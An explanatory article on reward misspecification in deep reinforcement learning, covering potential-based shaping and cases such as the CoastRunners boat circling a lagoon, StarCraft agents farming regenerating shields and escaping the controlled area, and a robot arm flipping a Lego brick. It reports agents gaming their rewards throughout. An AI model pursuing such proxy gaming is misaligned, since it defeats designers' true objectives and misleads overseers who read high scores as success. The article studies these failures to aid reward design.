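# Reward misspecification and unexpected behaviour in deep reinforcement learning agents

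## How a reward function stands in for a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to build programs that beat champions at Go, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control robot hands. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the program's actions. The designer writes a formula, called the reward function, that turns events into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase that number without being told how to do the task. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the formula and what the designer wants done, and it can lead a robot to score very well while doing the job badly.

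### Agents, rewards and returns

The *agent* is the program that makes the choices, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. For a simulated robot, the environment includes the robot's body, the objects around it and the simulator's physics. At each short time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, such as applying a force at each joint. The environment then moves to a new state, and the *reward function* gives the agent a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

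Training algorithms do not aim for the highest reward at any single step. They aim for the highest *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the standard definition, which appears for instance in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an episode with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

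where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A factor below 1 keeps the return finite even when an episode never ends, provided the rewards themselves stay within bounds. Since chance usually plays a part in what happens, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return on average.

The relative sizes of the rewards can determine which behaviour training favours. Suppose that a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward function gives 0.2 for every step in which the gripper holds the cup, and 1 for the step in which the cup arrives on the shelf, which ends the episode. One policy holds the cup for two steps and shelves it on the third. Its return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1, or 1.19. Another policy holds the cup until the episode times out after ten steps. Its return is 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9⁹), or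 1.30, so training favours this policy even though it never shelves the cup. If the designer halves the reward for holding, the two returns become 1.00 and 0.65, and training favours the policy that shelves the cup.

The network begins with random weights, so its first actions are random too. The algorithm runs some episodes, changes the weights to make actions that led to high returns more likely, and repeats. In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018), then a robotics researcher, put the experience needed for the standard simulated robot tasks of the time at between 100,000 and 10 million steps. Throughout training, only the reward marks one outcome as better than another.

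### Why designers pay for partial progress

The reward that matches the cup task most closely would be 1 when the cup reaches the shelf and 0 at every other time. A reward given only when the task is complete is called a *sparse reward*. It is unlikely to encourage unintended behaviour, but it is often very hard to learn from.

*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) gives both sparse and dense rewards for the same simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot hand has to turn an egg-shaped object to a target orientation. The sparse reward is 1 only when the egg is within 0.01 units of its target position and 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of its target angle. Random finger movements will almost never achieve this, so episode after episode ends with a return of zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for choosing one set of weights over another. Sparse rewards cause the same problem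 in robot manipulation generally. According to *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation* (2021), the agent reaches the goal only by chance, and training on complex tasks may never converge.

The dense version of the egg task gives a reward at every step, equal to the negative of the sum of the egg's distance from the target position and its error in angle. An accidental movement that turns the egg two degrees the right way now scores better than one that doesn't, so the algorithm can learn from it. Researchers call a reward for intermediate progress a *shaping reward*.

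The egg is an easy case because two simple measurements track progress to the goal. Picking up an object and putting it somewhere else has stages (reach, grasp, lift, carry, release), and the designer may need a separate term for each, with a weight that balances it against the others. The 0.2 for holding the cup was one such term. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020) states that writing such rewards by hand for every robot, task and environment is infeasible in most practical applications, and that they may bias the agent towards inferior behaviour. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a mathematical form called potential-based shaping.

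### The proxy and the true objective

A designer who adds shaping rewards replaces the *true objective* with a *proxy reward*. The true objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not anyone can write it as a formula. The proxy reward is the reward function that the training algorithm uses.

It is often hard to avoid rewarding a substitute for the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that a reward for winning alone gives no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition,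 many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

This is *reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, which is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while failing the true objective. Reward misspecification is a flaw in the formula, whereas reward hacking is something an agent does. A reward can be misspecified without being hacked. If the reward for holding the cup is cut to 0.1, the formula still rewards something of no value to the designer, but the best policy under it puts the cup on the shelf, so the mismatch does no harm.

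A rising reward during training cannot reveal a mismatch between the reward function and the task, because it only shows that the agent is getting better at the proxy. Someone has to measure the outcome in a second way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a set of small test environments, each with a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaved as intended. Elsewhere, a person often checks the behaviour by watching a video of the robot.

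Many researchers have little practice writing reward functions. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which already include a reward function. People who apply deep reinforcement learning to a real problem have to write their own, and Roy considers this a major factor in whether such projects succeed.

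### Three routes to the wrong behaviour

An agent can do the wrong thing without hacking its reward. Three different faults can produce behaviour that looks much the same on video, and each needs a different fix.

Sometimes the reward has a *wrong optimum*, meaning that the behaviour with the highest return is not what the designer wanted. The arm that held on to its cup was an invented example, but Peter Whidden met a real one when he trained an agent to play the game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he gave the agent a bonus whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored before. At first this worked, and the agent left the starting room and went outside. It then stopped in a corner of the first town that had animated water, flowers and people walking about. These moving elements kept combining into pictures that counted as new, so the agent earned more reward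 by standing still than by travelling on. Longer training or a better algorithm would not have helped, since the agent had already found the behaviour that gave the highest return. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

In other cases the behaviour that earns the most reward is the intended one, but the agent never learns it. It settles in a *local optimum*, a behaviour that small changes only make worse, although a very different behaviour would earn more. Irpan describes a run with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can move only forwards and backwards and whose reward is its velocity. The robot learned to travel along on its back. Irpan's best guess is that falling forward during random movements earned more than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward every time. On this account, a single large push then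 turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. After that the robot was always upside down, and learning to wriggle forward was easier than learning to get up and run, though nothing in the reward favours wriggling. Irpan's other example is Reacher, a two-segment arm that should bring its tip to a target point. In one failed run, the initial random weights happened to produce nearly maximal force at every joint, so the arm spun at high speed. Getting out of the spin would have taken several exploratory steps in a row against the motion, which never happened in that run.

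In the remaining case, the reward is sound but the environment contains a *loophole*, a route to the reward that the designer thought impossible or never considered. Jakob Foerster described an example to Dharna and colleagues from early experiments in which teams of agents fought small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, without any shaping reward. The rewards went up, and the researchers took this for progress. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside that area, the game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, took back control of the troops and fought for them. Rewarding wins was reasonable, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that the agents would be the ones giving the orders. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

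Dharna and colleagues admit that the distinction between a wrong optimum and a loophole is not sharp. If the StarCraft researchers had subtracted points whenever the built-in AI took over, the same episode would have counted as a flaw in the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview from the AI company DeepMind, avoids the question by treating both the training environment and the reward as part of the task specification. The distinction is still useful to a designer because it helps locate the fault.

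It matters more to tell a wrong optimum from a local one, which can be done in principle by comparing what the intended behaviour would earn under the proxy reward with what the agent earns. If the intended behaviour would earn more, the formula ranks the two correctly and the learning has failed. Anecdotes seldom include the numbers needed for this comparison. Irpan repeats a secondhand story of an agent that had to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, while most events inside the room lost it points, so the agent learned to leave at once and finish with zero. The story does not include enough detail to determine whether a skilled navigator could have finished above zero. If so, leaving was a local optimum. If not, it was the best policy available, and the reward was wrong.

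Irpan writes that "reward hacking is the exception" and that the much more common case is a poor local optimum, which comes from exploring too little before settling on a behaviour. This is one practitioner's judgement from 2018 rather than a count, and the algorithms of that time got stuck easily. Still, it is a useful warning against assuming that every video of strange behaviour shows an exploit. A common remedy for an agent that gets stuck is more reward shaping, but each new shaping term is another chance to create a wrong optimum.

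All three faults differ from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a wrong goal that happened to agree with the reward during training (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). For example, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents in a video game for reaching a coin that, during training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

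### Where the cases come from

Most of what people know about reward hacking comes from collected cases. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list since April 2018, when it had 30 entries. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues reported around 60, drawn from older lists and contributions by other researchers. Krakovna checks each submission for behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution, a test that deliberately excludes robots like the upside-down HalfCheetah.

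The newest large collection, by Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, dates from August 2026. It has 26 firsthand accounts representing the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers. Twelve of the 26 appear under the heading of reward hacking, and the rest include Go matches, language models and scientific discoveries. The team used its own networks and social media to ask for cases in which an AI system had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might look unsafe. It also approached people who had told team members a good story before.

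Firsthand accounts are more reliable than stories like the one about the room, which Irpan heard from others and never saw on video. They can establish that a behaviour occurred, and often which term or assumption caused it, but not how common it is. Nobody knows how many uneventful training runs there were for each one that made a good story, and researchers whose agents simply failed to learn had no reason to answer the call. The collections therefore cannot be used to test Irpan's view that local optima are the more common fault, because they leave out most of the failures it refers to.

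## Rewards for progress that can be collected in circles

Designers add shaping rewards so that an agent can learn a task a little at a time. But if the agent can undo its progress without penalty and then make it again, it may earn more by going back and forth than by finishing. Agents controlling a racing boat, a bicycle and teams of soldiers in a computer game have all learned to do this. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping rewards of a particular form cannot make such loops worthwhile.

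### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, they score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games with the score as the agent's reward.

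The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets. It timed its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

OpenAI adds that the score was higher than a boat can reach by completing the course normally. This matters more than the 20 percent figure because it means the behaviour that maximised the reward was not the intended one.

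The reward and the layout of the course together caused the problem. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for collecting items along a path seems a reasonable way to make it follow the path, but if the items reappear, the agent can keep earning reward by collecting the same ones. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had not included a lagoon. A designer would therefore have been unlikely to spot the problem from the scoring rule alone.

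OpenAI proposed several ways to rely less on a handwritten reward. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could also rate the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, which would probably give priority to finishing. OpenAI warned that if all the training games gave only a small penalty for driving off the road, the agent might wrongly conclude that doing so was a minor matter in a setting with higher stakes.

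### The bicycle that circled its starting point

The same fault appeared well before deep reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing stage of the work, in which agents learned to keep a simulated bicycle upright with only a penalty for falling over as feedback. At each time step, the agent received the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. In the first 151 attempts, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times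 before it could balance for 1,000 seconds, when Randløv stopped the training.

A penalty for falling gives the agent no reward to collect and no reason to go anywhere, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving the bicycle towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not punish the agent for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They remarked that the reward function "actually rewarded" this. The agent earned reward on roughly half of every circle, while the bicycle was getting closer to the goal, and lost nothing on the other half.

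Circling may not have been the best policy available. A bicycle heading straight for the goal earns the reward all the time, and a circling one earns it about half the time, but the straight ride ends at the goal while circling can go on indefinitely. Which has the higher return depends on the distance to the goal and the discount factor, so circling could have been the best policy under a misspecified reward or only a local optimum.

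Riding a bicycle is a much smaller obstacle for learned policies today. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes policies for racing a robot along trails, where how to define the reward is still an open question. It compares a policy whose training episodes ended whenever the robot left the trail with one that instead received a continuous reward for following it. In simulation, both kept to the trail equally well, and the one with the continuous reward was slightly faster, at 2.7 metres per second against 2.6.

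### The shields that grew back

The StarCraft agents that left the area where the training software controlled them came from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), now a popular benchmark for teams of learning agents. Each battle is between two small armies, and every unit has its own agent, so the agents have to coordinate their attacks.

To guide the agents, the SMAC designers added a dense reward for damage, measured as the hit points or shield points an enemy unit lost. The shields of the Protoss, one of the races in the game, recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shields recover and damaging them again, instead of eliminating the unit when they had the chance.

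Suppose, for illustration, that an enemy unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, that each point of damage earns a reward of 1, and that discounting is negligible. Destroying the unit at once earns 150. If the agents first strip the shields and let them recover ten times, they earn an extra 500 and can still earn the 150 by destroying the unit afterwards.

According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers patched this exploit, and the agents then managed to "break the simulator itself" by leaving the controlled area. The order of events is not entirely certain, because Foerster places the escape in the first SMAC experiments, before any reward shaping. The shield exploit depended on the reward for damage, and a better formula could have removed it, whereas running away worked even when the agents received no reward for damage.

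### A shaping reward that cancels around a loop

In all three cases the agent earned reward for every gain but lost none when the gain was reversed. The gains were reversed when the targets stood up again, the bicycle rode away from the goal and the shields recovered. An obvious repair is to subtract reward for losses as well. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out exactly how to do this when later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

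Their method begins with a *potential function*, written Φ (phi), which gives every state a number. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, likens it to a landscape laid over the states. States that the designer considers closer to success lie higher. When the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

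on top of the *base reward*, which is the reward function without any shaping. If γ is 1, the shaping reward is simply the change in height, positive for a climb and negative for a descent. If γ is below 1, the height of the new state counts for slightly less.

To see what this adds to the return, take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The return discounts each step's reward by one more factor of γ, so the shaping rewards contribute

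- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step, multiplied by γ: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step, multiplied by γ²: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears with a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) in the second and third lines. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. Each further step cancels the last positive term and adds a new one, and after n steps the total is

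γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. None of the states in between appear in it, so the route makes no difference.

The first term also disappears in the cases that matter. If the episode goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within bounds, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero. If the episode ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. What is left is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. For every policy, therefore,

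return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀).

Subtracting the same number from every policy's return cannot change which policy has the highest return, so a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Klassen notes that the identity holds for all policies, including poor ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the base reward.

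If a time limit ends the episode and the designer does not set the potential to zero at that point, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays in the sum, and the agent can increase its total reward by being in a state with high potential when time runs out. When γ is 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

### The same ten steps under two rewards

In a simplified example, a bicycle starts 20 steps from its goal. The base reward is 10 for arriving, which ends the episode, and 0 at all other times. The discount factor is 0.99. The bicycle can ride a ten-step loop in which five steps bring it closer to the goal and five return it to where it started.

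One designer adds a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away, much as in the first bicycle experiments. Another uses a potential, Φ, equal to how many steps closer to the goal the bicycle is than when it started, so Φ is 0 at the start and 5 at the point of the loop nearest the goal. The table covers one trip around the loop.

| Step | Φ before and after | One-sided reward | Potential-based reward |
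|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3 → 4 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 4 → 5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 5 → 4 | 0 | −1.04 |
| 7 | 4 → 3 | 0 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 3 → 2 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 9 | 2 → 1 | 0 | −1.01 |
| 10 | 1 → 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| **Total after discounting** | | **4.90** | **0** |

With the one-sided reward, the first lap is worth 4.90, and each later lap is worth about 10 percent less than the one before because its rewards come ten steps later. A bicycle that circles forever has a discounted return of 51.3. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 on each of the 20 steps and another 10 on arrival, for a discounted return of 26.5, so training favours circling.

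Whether circling earns a higher return than riding straight depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.9, circling forever would return 6.3 and the straight ride 10.1, because the later laps would count for almost nothing. The same one-sided reward can therefore be harmless at one discount factor and ruin the policy at another.

With the potential-based reward, the five steps towards the goal add 4.75 to the return and the five steps back subtract 4.75, so circling earns nothing, however many laps the bicycle completes. The shaping rewards on the straight ride also add zero to the return in total. The bicycle earns between 0.8 and 1 on each of the first 19 steps, then loses the whole gain on the last one, when the potential drops from 19 to the 0 of the end state. The return for the straight ride is therefore just the reward for arriving, which is worth 8.3 after discounting, compared with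 zero for circling.

A potential-based shaping reward can help even though it adds nothing in total, because it gives the agent feedback sooner. Under the base reward alone, an agent that has never ridden the bicycle to the goal gets no feedback about which direction is better. With the potential-based reward, even the first step towards the goal scores 0.99, and a step away scores about −0.99.

The StarCraft reward would need a similar change. The designers could have defined the potential as the negative of the enemy's total remaining hit points and shield points. The agents would still have earned a reward for damage, but they would have lost it again as the shields recovered, so the cycle would have gained them nothing.

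### What the designer still has to get right

The theorem holds for any potential function, so it doesn't help designers choose a useful one. Klassen explains that the ideal Φ would be the return that the best policy can earn from each state. Learning would then be easy, because the reward at every step would show whether the agent had just made a mistake. But anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers have to estimate them.

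Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a small square grid that an agent crosses from one corner to the opposite one, losing a point for every step. A move goes in the chosen direction with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. They reasoned that an agent heading for the goal would advance by about 0.8 squares per step, so they divided the remaining distance by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a second version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order on its way to the goal, and the potential had to include the number of flags already collected. Distance to the goal would have been a poor guide, since the next flag might lie in the other direction. Nobody has such a simple estimate of the remaining effort for a robot hand that has to turn an object.

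A poor potential can keep the agent from finding the best policy, even though it does not change which policy is best. Wiewiora shows why for algorithms that store *Q-values*, which are running estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. The proof compares an agent that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose Q-values start out higher by Φ. Given the same experiences, the two agents make the same updates throughout learning, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. Potential-based shaping therefore works like an initial guess about which states are valuable.

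A bad guess can make learning much slower. If the starting Q-values in a task with a goal are too low, the time the agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, that time grows only polynomially. Wiewiora's proof concerns Q-values stored in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network doesn't store them separately, so the exact equivalence does not carry over to deep reinforcement learning, but there is no reason to expect a misleading potential to be harmless there.

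Even a sensible potential can bring only modest gains on a complex robot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based terms with ordinary shaping terms for a simulated humanoid. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to how heavily the designer weighted them. This fits the theorem, since doubling a potential-based reward gives another potential-based reward with the same optimal policy, while doubling an ordinary shaping term can make it outweigh the task. For designers who spend much of their time adjusting weights, lower sensitivity to those weights may be worth more than faster learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* treats invariance (the optimal policy stays the same) and informativeness (the reward helps the agent learn) as separate properties that a designer should aim for.

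The theorem also guarantees that shaping preserves the base reward's optimal policy even when that reward is wrong, so it matters which part of a reward is the base. Sources disagree about this for CoastRunners. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. If that were so, a potential-based version would have solved the problem. But by OpenAI's account, the points for targets were the game's score, and the game gave no direct reward for progress, which would make the score the base reward. In that case, adding a potential-based bonus for the boat's position on the course would not have changed how much more reward the boat got for circling in the lagoon than for finishing. OpenAI would have had to replace the score with a reward for finishing before a potential-based bonus could help the boat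 find the way.

*The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) describes a competition for self-driving programs, won by the car that travelled furthest. The organisers measured distance along the lane so that going in circles or driving in the opposite lane did not affect it. They also recorded how long each car lasted before it left the road or hit something. A car could have improved this time by circling safely, but the organisers used it only to break ties. These were rules for judging rather than training rewards, but an agent trained on the distance measure would have had no reason to circle.

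Potential-based shaping also does not remove loopholes in the environment. In SMAC, handing control to the built-in AI was a good way to win battles, and a potential-based reward for damage would have preserved that advantage, as it would any other. A faulty reward can also do harm without a loop. Krakovna and colleagues describe a block-stacking task in which a robot arm earned its reward by turning a brick over instead of stacking it.

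## The brick that was turned over instead of stacked

In the DeepMind study *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robot arms to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They briefly mention an arm that turned the brick over instead, as one of three failures they encountered while designing the reward. They also give their final reward functions, so we can estimate how much reward each behaviour would have earned.

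### The task and its rewards

The simulated arm is a copy of the Jaco, a commercial robot arm that the team also had in its laboratory. The policy controls nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Two Lego Duplo bricks lie on a table, and the arm has to pick up one and stack it on the other. At each step, the policy receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the position of each brick relative to the *pinch site*, roughly where the fingertips would meet if they closed. It then sets the speed of every joint. A step lasts 50 milliseconds and an episode ends after 150 steps, so the arm has 7.5 seconds to finish.

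Popov and colleagues also trained the arm separately on lifting a brick from the table and on stacking a brick that it already held at the start. A sparse reward of 1 for success was enough for each half of the task, because random movements sometimes succeeded. It was not enough for the whole task, which an arm is very unlikely to complete by accident.

The team therefore added rewards for the stages in between. At each step, the agent receives only the reward for the most advanced stage it has reached.

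| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hand away from the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the hand gets closer |
| Pinch site inside a small box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the brick nears its place on the second one |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1 |

The smoothly rising rewards use the expression 1 − tanh²(w·d), where d is a distance and the constant w sets how quickly the expression falls as d grows. It equals 1 when the distance is zero and falls towards 0. The designers multiplied it by 0.125 for the approach to the first brick. For the approach to the second, they multiplied it by 0.25 and added the 0.25 reward for grasping.

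The printed formula for the complete reward appears to contain a misprint. For the stage where the brick is in the air, it uses the distance from the brick to the fingertips, but the table of rewards and the definition of the term both use the distance from the brick to its place on the second brick. A program that implemented the formula as printed would give a reward of nearly 0.5 per step for holding the brick anywhere above the table, and the agent would have no reason to bring it closer to the second brick.

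### How a flip came to count as a grasp

The designers wanted to reward grasping, but they based the reward on the height of the brick, not on whether the fingers had hold of anything. They used height as a substitute because, according to the table in the study, a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

Whether the substitute works depends on which point of the brick the program measures. Popov and colleagues write that the agent flipped the brick because the program had calculated the grasping reward with "the wrong reference point". Krakovna and colleagues and Irpan both say this point was the bottom face.

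Suppose, for illustration, that a brick is 4 cm tall.

| Position of the brick | Height of its bottom face | Height of its centre |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 cm | 2 cm |
| Held upright, 3 cm above the table | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| Upside down on the table | 4 cm | 2 cm |

If the program gives the reward whenever the brick's bottom face is at least 3 cm above the table, the arm can earn it by turning the brick upside down or by lifting it. If the program instead requires the brick's centre to be at least 5 cm above the table, the arm has to lift the brick, because turning a box over leaves its centre at the same height.

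The study does not include the faulty version of the reward, and later accounts of it differ. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the agent "was rewarded for the height of the bottom face", which suggests that a higher face earned more. Irpan also describes a reward based on how high the block was. In the comments under a copy of Krakovna and colleagues' post, a reader asked why the arm had not put the upturned brick on top of the other one, where its bottom face would have been higher still. According to the reply, the post gave a different impression, but the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm. Putting the upturned brick on the other one would have been harder and earned no more.

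The fixed reward is more plausible because it matches the 0.25 in the printed table. It also explains the behaviour better, because with a threshold, a flip earned as much as a proper lift. If the reward had risen with height, a flipped brick would have earned less than one lifted well clear of the table, and the agent would have had some reason to go on and lift it.

Even when height is measured at the right point, a brick may be high enough without the arm holding it, contrary to the designers' assumption. It may be leaning on top of the other brick or in mid-air after a toss. Popov and colleagues report neither behaviour. Both are harder to produce than a flip, and a toss would keep the brick high enough for only a few steps.

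The printed test for a completed stack leaves similar gaps. It checks only whether the centre of the first brick lies within a small box just above the second. An arm that holds the brick in the right place until time runs out earns 1 at every step without letting go. A brick placed upside down might also pass, depending on the size of the box. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, in which the top face of the red brick must be above its bottom face and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

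### Whether flipping was the best behaviour available

Under the printed rewards, stacking earns much more than flipping. An agent that never completes a stack can earn at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over the 150 steps of an episode before discounting. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 stack the bricks reliably.

The gap is wider for a plausible flip. If the arm turns the brick over by step 20 and then leaves it alone, it earns 0.25 on each of the remaining 130 steps, for a total of 32.5, or somewhat more if the brick lies close to the other one. If the arm instead completes a stack by step 50, the stack alone earns 100.

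Discounting favours the flip because it comes sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, the stack at step 50 is worth about two and a half times as much as the flip at step 20. With a factor of 0.95, the flip is worth slightly more. Stacking would therefore have had the higher return unless the discounting was unusually steep for a task of this length.

Given these numbers, flipping was a local optimum. An arm that pushes against a brick at random will sometimes tip it over, but stacking requires a long series of accurate movements. After the flip, the brick counted as grasped whether or not the arm was touching it. Under a reward without the smooth terms, the agent would have earned nothing extra for picking the brick up, and its reward would have increased again only when it finished the stack.

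The answer is different if the flip occurred while the team was training an agent on the lifting task alone, which the study does not rule out. There, the agent earns 1 for every step in which the brick is high enough. With the wrong reference point, the agent would earn as much per step for a flipped brick as for a lifted one, and would start earning it sooner. Flipping would then have been the best policy, and more training would only have made the agent flip the brick faster.

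Both possibilities involve a faulty reward, unlike the case of the upside-down HalfCheetah. The arm earned a reward for a grasp it had not made. A mistake in one term can evidently create a local optimum even if the reward as a whole still ranks the intended behaviour first.

It also mattered that the agent could collect the grasping reward at every step. In the potential-based form, where rewards cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier state, flipping the brick would have earned the 0.25 roughly once, and leaving it upside down would have earned nothing more.

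### A poor grip and a stack never attempted

In another of the three failures, the agent learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking it impossible or very difficult. The rewards for reaching and grasping do not depend on the grip. The agent earns 0.25 for holding the brick at a height of 3 cm, whether its fingers are on the sides or cover the underside that has to fit onto the other brick. The grip affects the return only when the agent tries to stack, and an agent that has never completed a stack has not experienced that effect.

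*Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021), a later DeepMind study of stacking, illustrates how much the grip can matter. Some gripper orientations are good enough only for moving a slanted cylinder, while others also allow the arm to stack it. Other objects in the way reduce the choice further.

In the remaining failure, the agent grasped the brick but did not stack it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues do not say exactly when the grasping reward ended. It could have been when the arm lowered the brick below the height threshold or when the fingers opened.

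An illustrative calculation shows why such a gap discourages stacking. Suppose the arm is holding the brick just above the other one and earning a reward of 0.5 per step, with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns another 50. If it tries to stack, it earns nothing for 10 steps while it lowers the brick. With probability p the stack then succeeds, and the arm earns 1 on each of the 90 remaining steps. Otherwise the brick falls out of reach and the arm earns nothing more. Without discounting, the attempt earns 90p on average, so it beats holding only if p is greater than 50/90, or about 0.56.

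An agent that has just learned to grasp will be far below that. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, an attempt is worth 4.5 on average and holding is worth 50, so training makes attempts rarer. The agent then gets less of the practice that would raise p. For a skilled agent with a success rate of 95 percent, an attempt is worth about 86, which is more than holding.

The 10-step gap further discourages stacking, even for an agent that could do it reliably. With fewer than 20 steps left, a certain success would earn less than continuing to hold the brick. Lowering the brick slightly and then raising it again loses reward and gains nothing, so cautious experiments also discourage the agent from stacking.

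The calculation depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If the arm can retrieve the brick within 20 steps and go back to earning 0.5 per step, it loses much less reward by failing, and stacking is worth trying once p exceeds about 0.27. The size of the holding reward matters about as much. With 0.25 per step instead of 0.5, and no second chance, the required probability falls from 0.56 to 0.28. The smooth term that rewards moving the brick towards its place also increases the reward for never putting it down.

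With the reward as printed, the agent's reward rises directly from about 0.5 per step to 1, as long as the brick stays above the threshold until it counts as stacked. That removes the gap, although an unskilled agent still risks dropping the brick.

### How the team got the bricks stacked

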